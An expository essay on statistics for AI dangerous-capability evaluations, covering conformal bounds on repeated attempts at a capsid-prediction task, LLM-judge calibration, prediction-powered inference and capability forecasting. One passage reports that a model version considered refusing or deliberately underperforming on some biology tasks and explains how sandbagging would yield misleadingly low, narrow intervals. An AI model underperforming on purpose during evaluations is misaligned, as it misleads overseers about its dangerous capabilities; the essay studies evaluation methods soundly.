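Some dangerous-capability tests consist of a single long task that the model attempts several times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes one such task, with eight attempts. Eight results can support a bound on the result of a ninth attempt, but they provide very little information about performance on any other task.

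### Predicting which shells assemble

Adeno-associated viruses (AAVs) do not cause disease, and gene therapies use them to carry DNA into cells inside a protein shell called the capsid. Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished capsid sequences, each altered by a short insertion, and the model had to estimate the probability that each would assemble into a working capsid. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing viral proteins, and treats it as an early indicator of that ability. Because the sequences are unpublished, Anthropic is confident that the model had not seen the answers in training.

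Anthropic ran the task in five set-ups:

- In the reasoning-only set-up, the model had no protein data and no protein language model, which is a model trained on protein sequences in much the way that a chatbot is trained on text.
- In the second, it could use ESM-2, an existing protein language model.
- In the other three, it had to train its own, using AAV sequences from the public ProteinGym collection, the general protein database Swiss-Prot, or both.

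The ProteinGym sequences come from a different variety of AAV, so they could mislead a model that relied on them uncritically. Each attempt allowed up to 24 hours of tool use, one graphics processor and two million tokens, but no internet access. The model submitted its predictions once and got no feedback.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen working capsid above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Anthropic considers the result notable if the mean AUROC over the eight reasoning-only attempts exceeds that of a simple application of ESM-2. Mythos 5 exceeded this threshold, as had every Anthropic model since Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also had the highest median score in all five set-ups.

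### Bounds from eight scores

Anthropic plots the individual scores on a chart. As an example, suppose eight attempts scored 0.69, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75, 0.76, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.79, with a mean of 0.75.

If a ninth attempt is exchangeable with these eight, it beats the best of them with probability 1/9. The best score, 0.79, is therefore an upper prediction bound with coverage 8/9, or 88.9%. This is split conformal prediction in its simplest form, with no predictor and with the AUROC itself as the nonconformity score. A 95% upper bound requires 19 attempts. The range from the worst score to the best covers the ninth with probability 7/9. A two-sided 95% range requires 39 attempts.

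The bound applies to one further attempt, but someone misusing a model could try many times. The probability that the next m attempts all stay at or below the best of the first eight is 8/(8 + m), which is 50% for eight more attempts and 7% for a hundred. Bounding the best of eight future attempts with 95% coverage would take 152 initial attempts. Retrying helps less on this task, because a user would not know which set of predictions was best without testing capsids in a laboratory.

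Anthropic's mark concerns the mean, which calls for a confidence interval. The table compares upper bounds for three different targets.

| Target and method | Upper bound | Coverage | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attempt: highest score | 0.79 | 88.9% | Exchangeable attempts |
| Median of all possible attempts: second-highest score | 0.78 | 96.5% | Independent attempts |
| Mean of all possible attempts: Student's t | 0.77 | 95% | Independent attempts with bell-shaped scores |
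| Mean of all possible attempts: Hoeffding | 1.00 | At least 95% | Independent attempts with scores between 0 and 1 |

Hoeffding's method adds 0.43 to the mean, which puts the bound above the highest possible score. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take about 600 attempts. Student's t widens the normal approximation because the spread is estimated from few observations. It gives a usable bound, but it assumes that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, and eight scores are too few to check that.

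The median is easier to bound. The second-highest score falls below the true median only if at least seven of the eight attempts do. If the attempts are independent, the probability of this is 9/256, or about 3.5%. An evaluator who can run only eight attempts might therefore do better to define the mark by the median.

As with repeated runs of the Virology Capabilities Test, more attempts do not reduce the error from the choice of items, which here are the 1,000 sequences. If half of the sequences assemble and the AUROC is 0.75, the standard error from that source is about 0.015 by a common approximation. The standard error from averaging the eight invented scores is 0.012. ESM-2 is scored on the same sequences, so some of the error from the choice of sequences cancels when the evaluator compares it with Claude Mythos 5.

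### Attempts are not tasks

The eight attempts are exchangeable because they share a task, a prompt, a budget and a set of sequences. A ninth result from another task, such as predicting which organs a capsid reaches, would differ from them systematically, so the 8/9 guarantee would not apply.

To get a guarantee for new tasks, an evaluator has to sample tasks. Suppose the evaluator draws two tasks at random from a large collection with comparable scores, then runs the model eight times on the first and once on the second. The best score on the first task will be at least as high as the score on the second with a probability between 1/2 and 8/9. The probability is close to 8/9 if the tasks are nearly alike, and close to 1/2 if scores vary much more between tasks than between attempts. Even a thousand attempts at the first task would not raise the lower limit of 1/2, because they would still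 sample only one task. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for a new task, however much tasks vary, takes 19 randomly drawn tasks with one attempt at each. Anthropic's automated tests for novel biological weapons consist of two tasks, which it did not draw at random from a larger collection.

Even a change of set-up within one task can break exchangeability. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and, to a lesser extent, Mythos Preview did worse when they had the ProteinGym sequences than when they had only their own reasoning or ESM-2. An upper bound for Opus 4.8 based on its ProteinGym attempts would therefore tend to be too low for its reasoning-only attempts. Each model made 40 attempts across the five set-ups, which would be enough for a 95% bound if the attempts were exchangeable.

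### From scores to the CB-1 and CB-2 judgments

Anthropic's safety policy defines two levels of chemical and biological capability. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons and use them. A CB-2 model can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as CB-1 and would need compelling evidence to decide otherwise. The automated tests provided only part of the support for this decision. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 does not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

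The capsid task was one of the three strongest pieces of evidence that Mythos 5 might be CB-2, along with a planning exercise and red-teaming, in which experts probed the model for dangerous help. Passing the capsid task's mark mattered little because all recent models pass it. Anthropic was more impressed that Mythos 5 kept its score when it had the misleading ProteinGym sequences, which it took as a sign of better scientific judgment. As evidence against CB-2, Anthropic cited the model's lack of original ideas and its habit of carrying out plans even after detecting flaws in them. In a separate uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people, five teams planned catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5, and every plan had critical gaps.

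In the planning exercise, six biologists each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease, and two of the other three outscored all the specialist teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the teams would be exchangeable, and non-specialists would take the top two places with probability 3/6 × 2/5, or 20%. The result is consistent with Anthropic's suggestion that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to rule out a moderate advantage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that specialists came out slightly ahead when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams.

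Dyno's other task, which asks for RNA sequences that score highly on an undisclosed measurement, has results from 57 human participants. One of Mythos 5's eight attempts beat the best human design. If the model's attempts were exchangeable with the participants' results, one of its eight would rank first among the 65 with probability 8/65, or 12%, so this result is weak evidence that the model is better than the group. Anthropic sensibly applies its thresholds for this task to the model's mean, and the mean design score passed the lower threshold, the 75th percentile of the human scores.

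In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5, based partly on three runs of one task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that its automated biology scores were similar to or slightly better than those of Mythos 5, but cites a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in another. If the three runs were exchangeable, the Mythos 5 run would have a one-in-three chance of ranking first. The size of the gap and the way Opus 5 failed, by getting stuck checking its own work, are more persuasive than the ranking. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run the experiment at scale.

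### Which error an upper bound limits

An interval can show whether a score is precise enough to place the model below a threshold, but not whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist.

Let θ be the model's expected score and c the threshold. Let U be an upper bound that is at least θ with probability 95%. The evaluator declares the model below the threshold only if U < c. If the model is at or above the threshold, a false declaration requires U < c ≤ θ, so U must be below θ, which happens at most 5% of the time. An upper bound therefore limits the risk of false reassurance. A lower bound limits the risk of declaring that a model exceeds the threshold when it does not, which leads the developer to impose unnecessary safeguards.

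On the capsid task, Anthropic compares the plain mean with the mark, which gives no such protection. If a model's expected score exactly equals the mark, its observed mean will fall below the mark about half the time. In the invented example, suppose ESM-2 scores 0.76. The model's mean is 0.75, so by this comparison it has not passed, although three of its eight attempts scored higher than ESM-2. The 95% upper bound on the model's expected score, from Student's t, is 0.77, so the evaluator cannot rule out that the expected score exceeds the mark. A cautious rule would count the mark as passed until the upper bound fell below it.

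The interval's guarantee covers only later attempts made in the same way as the first eight. Better prompts or tools could raise every later score, and a model that deliberately underperformed could produce low scores with a narrow interval. Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic ran the capsid task on the final model and reports that refusals did not lower its scores.

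The CB-2 threshold has no number, so there is no c to compare an upper bound with. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November models. He quotes the graders' estimate that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not reach CB-2, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model that does.

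Without a fixed number, much of the argument depends on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a modest gain over Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes Opus 5.5 as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1. Several modest gains can add up to a large one even if no single comparison looks alarming, and the uncertainty in each comparison makes the total harder to judge.

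### How Anthropic's system cards report uncertainty

In June, Anthropic plotted every capsid attempt, with boxes showing the spread of each group of eight, but gave no interval for the mean. Readers could see how much the attempts varied, but not how sure they could be from eight scores whether the model had passed the mark.

For Opus 5 in July, Anthropic tested several versions saved during training and reported the highest score on each test. This is a reasonable way to estimate the most the model can do, but the highest score tends to be partly luck. If three versions were equally good and their mean scores had normally distributed errors, the highest of the three would on average be 0.85 standard errors above the true value. One result on a long virology task was 0.802, against a threshold of 0.80. Anthropic described this result as meeting the benchmark and did not give an interval.

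In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added 95% bootstrap intervals to the Virology Capabilities Test and to a test of whether models can design DNA that evades the screening of synthetic-DNA orders. It also showed each red-teamer's rating separately, which revealed a disagreement that an average would have hidden. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The capsid results still had boxes and points but no interval for the mean.

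Anthropic also updated the software that runs the Virology Capabilities Test. After the update, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. The new intervals do not account for this variation between set-ups, which is the omission Messing criticises.

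## Answers graded by a language model: conformal intervals for the expert's grade

Exact-match marking works for the Virology Capabilities Test, but other dangerous-capability tests ask for free text, such as a laboratory protocol. Experts need a long time to read hundreds of these answers, so evaluators often have a second language model, called a judge, grade them using a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. The judge's grade may differ from an expert's.

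Split conformal prediction needs almost no adaptation to put an interval around the expert's grade. The judge is the fixed predictor, the expert's grade is its target, and the calibration set contains answers that both have graded. The calibration answers are exchangeable with the new ones if they are drawn at random from the same pool. Calibrating on an older model's answers does not ensure exchangeability, because the judge may make different errors on a newer model's longer and more polished writing.

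### Nine conformal methods on human ratings

Sheng, Liu and colleagues tested this approach on ordinary writing and reasoning tasks in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 1,600 summaries from the SummEval dataset and 1,400 dialogue summaries from DialSumm. Three people had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance, and the target was the average of the three ratings. They also used four sets of about 200 reasoning answers, rated for overall quality. The judges were GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all well behind current models.

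A judge model may output "4" when it gave that rating nearly all the probability, or only slightly more than it gave 3. Sheng and colleagues therefore used the judge's probabilities for all five ratings as X, and compared nine ways of turning them into an interval. Conformalized quantile regression, for example, estimates a low and a high percentile of the human rating for each answer. Its nonconformity score is the distance from the human rating to the nearest end of that range, counted as negative if the rating is inside. Calibration then widens or narrows every range by the same amount. Another method, R2CCP, estimates the probability of each possible rating and keeps the ratings above a calibrated cut-off.

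They randomly split each dataset in half 30 times, each time calibrating on one half and measuring coverage on the other, with a target of 90%. R2CCP gave the best balance of width and coverage. The table shows its results with GPT-4o mini as the judge, before and after an adjustment for discrete ratings. The widest possible interval is 4 points.

| Ratings | Width before | Coverage before | Width after | Coverage after |
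|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% | 0.68 | 92.2% |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% | 0.91 | 91.0% |
| Summaries: relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% | 1.97 | 93.4% |
| Summaries: coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% | 2.62 | 92.8% |
| Reasoning: reading comprehension (DROP) | 2.43 | 84.7% | 2.41 | 89.2% |
| Reasoning: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.15 | 85.1% | 2.09 | 86.9% |

The adjustment moves each end of an interval to a rating that a person could give. With whole-number ratings, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3. Shrinking it to 3 alone removes no possible ratings, so coverage stays the same. Expanding it to run from 2 to 4 adds two possible ratings, so coverage can rise but not fall. The average width hardly changes because some ends move inwards and others outwards.

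The widths show where the judge is useful. The 0.7-point interval for consistency could be narrow enough for many decisions, but the 2.6-point interval for coherence covers about two-thirds of the scale.

Some of the other methods fell far short of 90% coverage on the reasoning answers. CHR, for example, covered between 69% and 79% with GPT-4o mini. An average of 69% over 30 splits points to some departure from the basic procedure. Sheng and colleagues suggest that these datasets were too small for good calibration, but a small calibration set only makes coverage vary more from split to split. It cannot lower the average over random splits below the target if the fitting and calibration data are separate. Part of the cause seems to be interval ends that stop just short of a possible rating, because the adjustment raised CHR's coverage to between 79% and 83%. A method designed for ordered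 categories did worse, covering 14% of the fluency ratings even after the adjustment. An evaluator who uses a more elaborate method should check its coverage on expert grades not used for calibration.

Sheng and colleagues also propose replacing the judge's grade with the midpoint of the interval. GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings were almost 2 points from the human average, while the midpoints were about 0.5 points from it. Ranking improved much less. The rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.33 for fluency and fell slightly for consistency. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from correcting a judge that is too harsh or too lenient overall, and the midpoint is unlikely to make a poor judge much better at telling good answers from bad ones.

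### Why the intervals cannot be averaged

Safety thresholds usually apply to a mean grade. Averaging the lower ends of all the item intervals, and likewise the upper ends, does not give a 95% interval for the mean, as two invented cases show.

Suppose the judge matches the expert on 960 of 1,000 calibration answers and grades each of the other 40 50 points too low. For 95% coverage, the method takes the 951st smallest error, which is zero. Each new answer therefore gets a zero-width interval, which contains the expert's grade about 96% of the time. Averaging these intervals over 100 new answers gives a single number, the judge's mean grade. It equals the expert's mean only if the judge matches the expert on all 100 answers, which has probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%.

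Suppose the judge is always off by exactly 10 points, too high or too low with equal probability and independently for each answer. Every interval extends 10 points either way, and so does their average. But the errors largely cancel in the mean, whose standard error over 100 answers is 1 point, so a margin of 2 points would be enough.

The averaged interval has coverage near zero in the first case and near 100% in the second, although the item intervals meet their target in both. Conformal calibration limits how often the errors are large. The error of a mean also depends on the size of the rare large errors, whether they lean in one direction, and how they are related to one another.

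### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the mean directly. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The judge grades a large set of N answers, experts and the judge both grade a separate random set of n answers, and the estimate is

average judge grade on the large set + average of (expert grade − judge grade) on the small set.

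Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 protocols. On 50 others, drawn at random from the same collection, the judge passes 33 and the experts pass 27. The experts fail seven that the judge passed and pass one that the judge failed. The average difference is −6/50, or −12 points, so the estimate is 48%. The experts' grades alone would have given 54%, but the judge passed 66% of those 50 protocols, compared with 60% of the 1,000, which suggests that the 50 were better than average.

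*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size.

 For pass-or-fail grades, the same 2026 paper gives the exact variance as

p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n,

where p is the judge's pass rate, d is the rate at which judge and expert disagree, and b is the judge's average bias. With p = 0.60, d = 0.16 and b = 0.12, the standard error is 5.6 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 37% to 59%. The 50 expert grades alone would give a margin of 14 points instead of 11. Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the second term, so grading more protocols with the judge would barely help.

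The interval has no finite-sample guarantee, because the factor of 1.96 comes from the normal approximation. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the two averages would give one, but the margin in this example would be 47 points. The difference between two grades can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the margin for the small set. For 27 passes out of 50, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 39% to 68%, and it does not use the judge's grades. With so few expert grades, an evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage does better with that interval, though sharper inequalities could make the judge worth including in larger samples.

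PPI++, a refinement, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the data, which should be near zero for a useless judge. Its inventors wrote that it always improves on intervals from the expert grades alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds only in large samples. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between the judge's and the experts' grades exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 expert grades. The usual version also estimates the weight and the mean from the same grades, and its standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the weight. In an experiment on protein-structure data with 20 labels, its intervals covered the true mean 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Estimating the weight on one half of the labels and the mean on the other, then swapping the halves, restored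 the coverage but widened the intervals.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, adds that an interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. If an evaluator keeps collecting expert grades until the interval excludes the danger threshold, the interval no longer has its stated coverage.

### Small samples and the evalstats study

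Many evaluators skip the correction and run ordinary statistics on the judge's grades after checking that the judge agrees well with a few human graders. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice in simulations and found that it can report differences that do not exist (false positives) even when agreement is high. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was greatest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. A judge with such a score can still favour longer answers, for instance. The risk probably peaks there because a statistical test detects a consistent bias more easily when the judge's grades contain little random error.

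The same problem occurs with real data. Arawjo took 860 essays by students learning English, written on four topics, and averaged the grades of six judges. Agreement with human raters on 30 essays per topic was 0.66, conventionally called "substantial". The judges' grades differed significantly between topics (p ≈ 0.0002), but the human grades for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). A prediction-powered correction raised the first p-value to 0.31. Over 300 random choices of the human-graded sample, the corrected test was significant 5% of the time, the intended rate.

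The study's software, evalstats, applies such corrections automatically. It refuses to report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human grades, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or condition, chosen at random. The gain from adding a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its grades and the human ones. With n human grades among N answers, the effective number of human grades is about

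n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

With 30 human grades, 300 answers and ρ² = 0.4, this comes to 47. Below ρ² = 0.2 the judge is hardly worth using.

These recommendations come from simulations of millions of artificial datasets with many kinds of judge bias, and they are not guaranteed to hold for a judge that errs in some other way. They also conflict with the advice in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* to use the bootstrap for small samples. Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow below 100 items, consistent with earlier simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, so the bootstrap looks like a poor choice here.

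The judge and the experts may agree on all 30 answers in the sample, especially on a dangerous-capability test, where a model may fail nearly every task. The correction then treats the judge as perfect, although 30 agreements in a row are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. Arawjo suggests addressing this by adding two invented answers to the sample, one that the judge grades too high and one that it grades too low.

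### Certifying an agent from fifty checks

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, uses expert checks without relying on a judge's quality scores. The evaluator asks the system each question ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by size. A person then marks the most common answer right or wrong on 50 to 100 randomly chosen questions. If c of the n answers are right, the system's reliability level is

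c / (n + 1).

If 47 out of 50 are right, the level is 47/51, or 92.2%. In the experiments, with 82 to 500 benchmark items used for calibration, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on grade-school mathematics and 69.9% on a programming test.

The nonconformity score is the correct answer's rank by frequency, with 1 for the most common answer. Split conformal prediction determines how many of the top answers to keep for a coverage level chosen in advance. Mouzouni instead reports the highest coverage level at which the top answer alone is enough, and describes this level as a lower bound on how often that answer will be right.

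The conformal theorem does not support that description, because it requires the evaluator to choose the level before seeing the calibration data, and here the data determine the level. Suppose a system's top answer is right on 90% of all questions. With 50 checks, the reliability level exceeds 90% whenever at least 46 answers are right, which happens 43% of the time. The reliability level is better read as an estimate of accuracy, adjusted slightly downwards. For 47 right answers out of 50, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a true 95% lower bound of 85.2%.

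For a dangerous capability, the adjustment also goes in the wrong direction, because a developer needs an upper bound to rule out a risk. A model with no correct top answers in 50 has a reliability level of zero, but its true rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Scoring only the most common answer can also hide a risk. A model that gives a working protocol in three attempts out of ten and the same faulty one in the other seven gets no credit for that question, although a persistent user might find the working version.

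The answer sets can also fall short of their guaranteed coverage in practice. If the correct answer never appears among the samples, the guarantee requires an infinite set, but a real set contains only answers that the system produced. With a 90% target, GPT-4.1's sets contained the correct answer for 83.8% of questions on a general-knowledge test and 70.7% on the programming test. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to questions that the model could not solve.

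The guarantee assumes that the checked questions and later ones are exchangeable. According to Mouzouni, this can fail when questions are hand-picked or chosen by an adversary, or when the system is updated. Contamination need not break exchangeability within a public benchmark, because random halves of it are equally exposed. But the resulting level does not apply to new questions, so Mouzouni recommends calibrating on questions from the field where the system will be used.

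### When the judge has seen the calibration answers

A judge can be contaminated even if the tested model is not. The judge's training data may include the calibration answers with their expert grades, or discussions of how experts applied the rubric. It will then agree with the experts more closely on those answers than on new ones, and the calibration errors will be too small.

Suppose a judge has memorised the expert grades for half of a large calibration set and reproduces them exactly. A 95% interval misses the expert's grade on 5% of the calibration answers. These misses are all in the unseen half, where they make up 10% of the answers. The interval therefore covers the expert's grade on only about 90% of new answers, and coverage falls further as the contaminated fraction grows.

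Prediction-powered inference can be affected more, because it uses the expert-graded answers to estimate the judge's bias. In the example with 1,000 protocols, a judge that had memorised all 50 expert grades would show no bias on them. The correction would be zero, and the estimate would stay at 60% with a margin of only 3 points, instead of 48% with a margin of 11 points. If the judge were too strict on new answers, the estimate would be too low and would make a dangerous model look safe.

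An evaluator can cause the same problem without a leak by adjusting the judge's prompt after seeing where it disagrees with the experts. Arawjo warns that even informal adjustments count, and advises tuning the judge on separate answers.

Random splits cannot show whether a judge was trained on the whole dataset. SummEval dates from 2021, before any of the judges that Sheng and colleagues tested, so the judges' training data may have included its human ratings. If it did, both halves of every split were equally exposed, and coverage would look correct even if the intervals were too narrow for new summaries. An evaluator can test for this by having experts grade newly written answers that have never left the organisation, then comparing the judge's errors on them with its errors on older answers of the same kind. If the errors on the new answers are clearly larger, the evaluator should calibrate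 on the new answers alone.

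## Forecasting a score before the test is run: earlier models as calibration data

Dangerous-capability tests require compute and time as well as expert grading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must take over step by step, and allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Ten attempts at one range can use a billion tokens, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that scores would probably keep rising with more tokens. Testers also have limited time. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it skipped 3 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, because of infrastructure and timing constraints. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to assess the model's hacking abilities.

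A forecast of the score could help a developer decide which tests to run first, and whether to prepare safeguards while the model is still in training. The evaluator could also compare the actual score with the forecast, since a score far outside the forecast interval is a reason to look for leaked answers or a grading fault.

Each data point in such a forecast is a model. X might be the model's training compute, release date or scores on cheaper tests, and Y is its score on the costly test. Each earlier model supplies one calibration error, as in the invented example with 19 virology forecasts. The coverage guarantee requires the new model to be exchangeable with the earlier ones.

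### Forecasts from cheaper tests

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress to fill gaps in a table of public benchmark scores. It works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In the complete parts of the table, two factors explain over 90% of the variation between models. BenchPress converts each percentage to log-odds, which keeps the forecasts between 0 and 100%, and then fits two hidden numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.

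Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested it on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release plus five known scores for the new model. The median error was 4.8 points, close to the 4.6 points for scores hidden at random. This is encouraging for a typical forecast, but the width of a 90% or 95% interval depends on the largest errors, which the median does not measure.

The 2,604 scores in the table also overstate the amount of calibration data, because a model's forecast errors can be related across benchmarks. If a new model is unusually good at long tasks, the forecasts for all the long-task benchmarks will be too low. Each benchmark provides at most one separate calibration error per earlier model tested on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept benchmarks with as few as eight models, but a 90% interval needs at least nine. An evaluator could add errors from other benchmarks,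 but the guarantee would then require errors on a virology test to be exchangeable with errors on mathematics and coding tests.

### Forecasts from training compute

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its number of parameters and the compute and data used to train it. Developers fit the formula to small training runs and extrapolate to much larger ones. Ordinary regression gives an interval for the forecast, assuming the formula is right and the errors follow a bell curve.

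In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated results resembling those of Pythia, a published family of language models in many sizes, and checked intervals for the loss at larger scales than any used for calibration. The 95% regression intervals covered the loss only 61.3% of the time. Split conformal intervals, which used the error on a logarithmic scale as the nonconformity score, were wider and covered it 89.7% of the time, against a target of 90%.

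The conformal theorem cannot fully explain this success. It applies to any fitted scaling law, but only if the calibration errors are exchangeable with the new one, and errors usually grow with the distance of the extrapolation. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a typical size proportional to the number of doublings of compute beyond the largest fitted run. If an evaluator calibrates one doubling out and forecasts three doublings out, the nominal 90% interval will contain the true score only 42% of the time. The 89.7% must therefore depend partly on how the simulation generated its errors, and real training runs may behave differently.

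Calibration runs should lie as far beyond the fitted data as the forecast does. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, similarly test their formula by holding out the runs with the most compute or the most data and fitting to the rest. The formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons, and the two exceptions led them to propose conformal intervals for any fitted scaling law. However, a developer training its largest model so far has no runs at that scale to calibrate on.

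Even a perfect interval for the loss would not be an interval for a benchmark score. Loss can fall smoothly as compute grows, but results on individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that earlier studies disagree on whether such results are predictable. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts scores from a few hidden abilities that grow with scale, rather than from the loss. Nearly all its 95% intervals contained the observed score, but they were wide for GPQA and MuSR, two reasoning tests on which larger models are not reliably better. The intervals are also not distribution-free, because they depend on the statistical model being right.

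### A forecast that came true too early

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted Cybench scores from release dates alone. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score. In February 2025 they forecast that the best agents would reach 66% by January 2026 and 90% around December 2026. The 95% interval for the December 2026 date ran from April 2026 to April 2029.

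Anthropic measured 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, 93% for Opus 4.6, two months before the interval began. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic used 37 of the 40 challenges and its own set-up. But Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved through larger initial training, and developers were starting to train models to reason for longer before answering.

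Pimpale and colleagues computed the interval by resampling the models in their dataset. Resampling measures how much the forecast depends on which models were included, but not the effect of a change in training methods. Conformal calibration would have needed errors from earlier forecasts made at least a year ahead. Some of their backtests covered only two months, and there were few frontier models to test. Ten releases in a year supply ten errors, but a new training method can shift all of them at once.

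### AgentPulse: hourly ratings of 50 agents

Calibration data are much easier to collect when a score changes every hour. Yuxuan Gao, Megan Wang and Yi Ling Yu do this with AgentPulse, the rating system behind *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*. Each agent's rating is

0.35 B + 0.25 A + 0.20 S + 0.20 E.

B is the agent's average on five benchmarks, with 0.5 filled in for missing results. A measures adoption through downloads and GitHub stars, S measures the sentiment of online posts, and E measures the health of the software project, including how many reported issues its maintainers close. Nearly two-thirds of the rating therefore does not depend on benchmarks. Among 11 agents, the rating's correlation with scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 0.03, partly because closed-source agents get no credit for adoption. The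 companion paper, *AgentPulse* (2026), defends the mixture on the grounds that developers also care whether an agent is reliable and well maintained. The mixture is a drawback for measuring a dangerous capability, because an unpopular agent may be just as good at hacking as a popular one.

The forecast starts from the current rating and moves it towards an average by 0.3% of the gap for each hour ahead. The table compares conformal intervals, calibrated on 30% of the history, with conventional intervals that assume changes follow a bell curve. Both target 80% coverage.

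| Hours ahead | Conformal coverage | Conformal width | Conventional coverage | Conventional width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.016 | 94% | 0.021 |
| 6 | 83% | 0.044 | 89% | 0.051 |
| 24 | 81% | 0.098 | 83% | 0.103 |
| 48 | 80% | 0.152 | 80% | 0.145 |
| 72 | 79% | 0.195 | 78% | 0.178 |

Coverage stays close to 80% throughout, but the intervals soon become wide. After three days they span 0.195, more than the gap between the ratings of Claude Code (0.606) and SWE-agent (0.431). A forecast of a dangerous capability would have to look months ahead.

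The coverage at each horizon is also an average over agents. Gao and colleagues classify an agent as volatile if sentiment about it differs strongly between online platforms. For the 15 volatile agents, average coverage was only 64.6%. Calibrating them separately from the 35 stable agents raised their average coverage to 80.4% and widened their intervals by an average of 22%. Calibrating each group separately is called Mondrian conformal prediction.

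Some of these figures conflict. Coverage of 80% for stable agents and 64.6% for volatile ones implies an average of about 75% over all 50, but Gao and colleagues report 80.4%. They also report five volatile agents with coverage below 75% in one place and 11 in another. In theory, separate calibration should help here, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could similarly group models by developer or training method, but a new generation of models has no forecast errors of its own to calibrate with at first.

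### Adjusting the interval after each miss

A new version of an agent can change its rating abruptly, so AgentPulse also uses adaptive conformal inference. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed this method for data whose distribution changes over time. It replaces the fixed error rate α with a working value αₜ, which it updates after each result:

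αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest interval missed the result and 0 if it covered it, and γ is the step size. With a target of α = 0.10 and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, each covered result raises αₜ by 0.0005, which slightly narrows the next interval. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens it. These changes cancel out when one result in ten is a miss.

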